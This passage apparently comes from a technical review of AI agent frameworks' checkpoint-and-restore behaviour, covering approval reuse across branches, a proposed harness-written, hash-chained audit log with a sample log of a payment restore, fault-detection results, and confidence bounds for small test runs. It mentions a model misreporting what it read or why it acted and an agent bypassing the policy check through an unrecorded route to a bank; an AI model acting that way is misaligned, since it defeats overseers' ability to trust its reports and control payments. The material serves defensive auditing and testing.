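These results apply to the particular versions and paths Khan tested. He works alone and distributes REMIT, a package that fixes some of the LangGraph failures. The test code was still private when the paper came out, so outsiders couldn't rerun it.

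A framework could meet the whole contract and still exceed an approval's budget, because the contract allows an effect once on each branch. Two requested branches could each pay Bob $500, for example. The tester therefore still needs test 9 to find out whether the branches share one authorization ledger.

### What the audit log needs

After a real restore, someone may have to work out why Bob received $500 or $1,000. The agent's conversation won't be enough, because the restore may have removed part of it. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the software around the model write a record whenever state moves, for instance when a tool runs or a checkpoint is restored. The model shouldn't write these records, since it may misreport what it read or why it acted.

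Their format includes the approval's ID and use count, the tool and its arguments, the time, and fingerprints of the loaded rule files. For a restore, it also includes the IDs of the restored snapshots and the external effects that had already happened. To reconstruct a branched run, a developer should add a branch label, the policy version used for each check, and the action identity that the ledger uses to match repeated calls.

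With these fields, the log of a correctly handled restore might look like this:

```
31 approve  A-7        pay acct_bob 500 usd INV-88  budget 1  policy 12  branch 1
32 claim    A-7 use 1  pay acct_bob 500 usd INV-88            policy 12  branch 1
33 receipt  A-7 use 1  payment 9041                                      branch 1
34 restore  checkpoint B, by operator; already done: payment 9041        branch 2
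35 request  pay acct_bob 500 usd INV-88                       policy 12  branch 2
36 result   returned from entry 33, no new payment                       branch 2
```

An auditor can see that the agent requested the payment twice and the service made it only once. If entry 36 were a new payment under A-7, the use count would show that the agent had exceeded the approval. Without the branch labels, an auditor could mistake entry 35 for an ordinary repeat within one run. The auditor also needs the policy version if someone changes the rules between entries 32 and 35.

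Each log record should contain a hash of the one before it, so that changing or deleting a record breaks the chain of hashes. Someone could still replace the whole log with an old copy, so the developer should also keep the latest hash somewhere else.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their format on 240 runs, half of them with a deliberate fault. One of the six kinds of fault was reusing an approval after a rollback. They detected 16.7% of the faulty runs from a log of tool calls alone and 98.3% from the full records. Without the fields for approvals and for linking snapshots to the model server's cache, they traced only 65.0% of the faults to the right step, down from 98.3%. They chose both the faults and the fields, so real incidents may be harder to trace.

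Storage and time overhead are unlikely to be an obstacle. The average record was 524 bytes, and writing one for a restore typically took about 15 microseconds.

The log can still miss a payment if the agent reaches the bank by a route the software doesn't record, so auditors should regularly compare the log with the bank's list of payments. If a payment appears only on the bank's list, the agent or somebody else has bypassed the policy check.

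### How far small tests reach

Suppose an agent fails in all n test runs. The lowest failure rate that fits this result at 95% confidence is the value of p for which

pⁿ = 0.05.

At any lower rate, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. If the agent never fails in n runs, the highest rate that fits is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The table applies these formulas to Zheng and colleagues' experiment with Claude Code and to a test with no failures in 282 cases. Xu and colleagues used that number of matched workflows to compare CapLease with other defences.

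| Result | Calculation | Likely failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 duplicate payments in 10 restores | 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74 | Above about 74% |
| 2 revived approvals in 2 attempts | 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 0.22 | Above about 22% |
| 0 failures in 282 cases | 1 − 0.05^(1/282) ≈ 0.011 | Below about 1.1% |

These are one-sided bounds, so the first is slightly higher than the lower end of the two-sided interval for the same experiment.

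Ten runs are enough to reveal a serious problem, but showing that a problem is rare takes far more. A system could pass 282 cases without a failure and still have a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, a company that restores 10,000 payment runs would expect about 100 failures. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The formulas also assume that the runs are independent and resemble the cases the company will meet. Repeating the same scripted crash 3,000 times doesn't count as 3,000 cases, because the script does the same thing each time. Adding stopping points and checkpoints to scripted tests is more useful than repeating them. Repetition helps when a real model or the timing of several processes can change the result. Even then, 282 clean workflows with simulated services don't give the failure rate at a bank that handles keys differently,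 or against an attacker who looks for the one case that fails.

A software update can also make test results obsolete. Users reported two resume faults in LangGraph's 1.1 versions that Khan did not find in 1.2.9, and a later release could introduce new ones. The builder should rerun the tests whenever the framework, the model, the policy check or a connected service changes.
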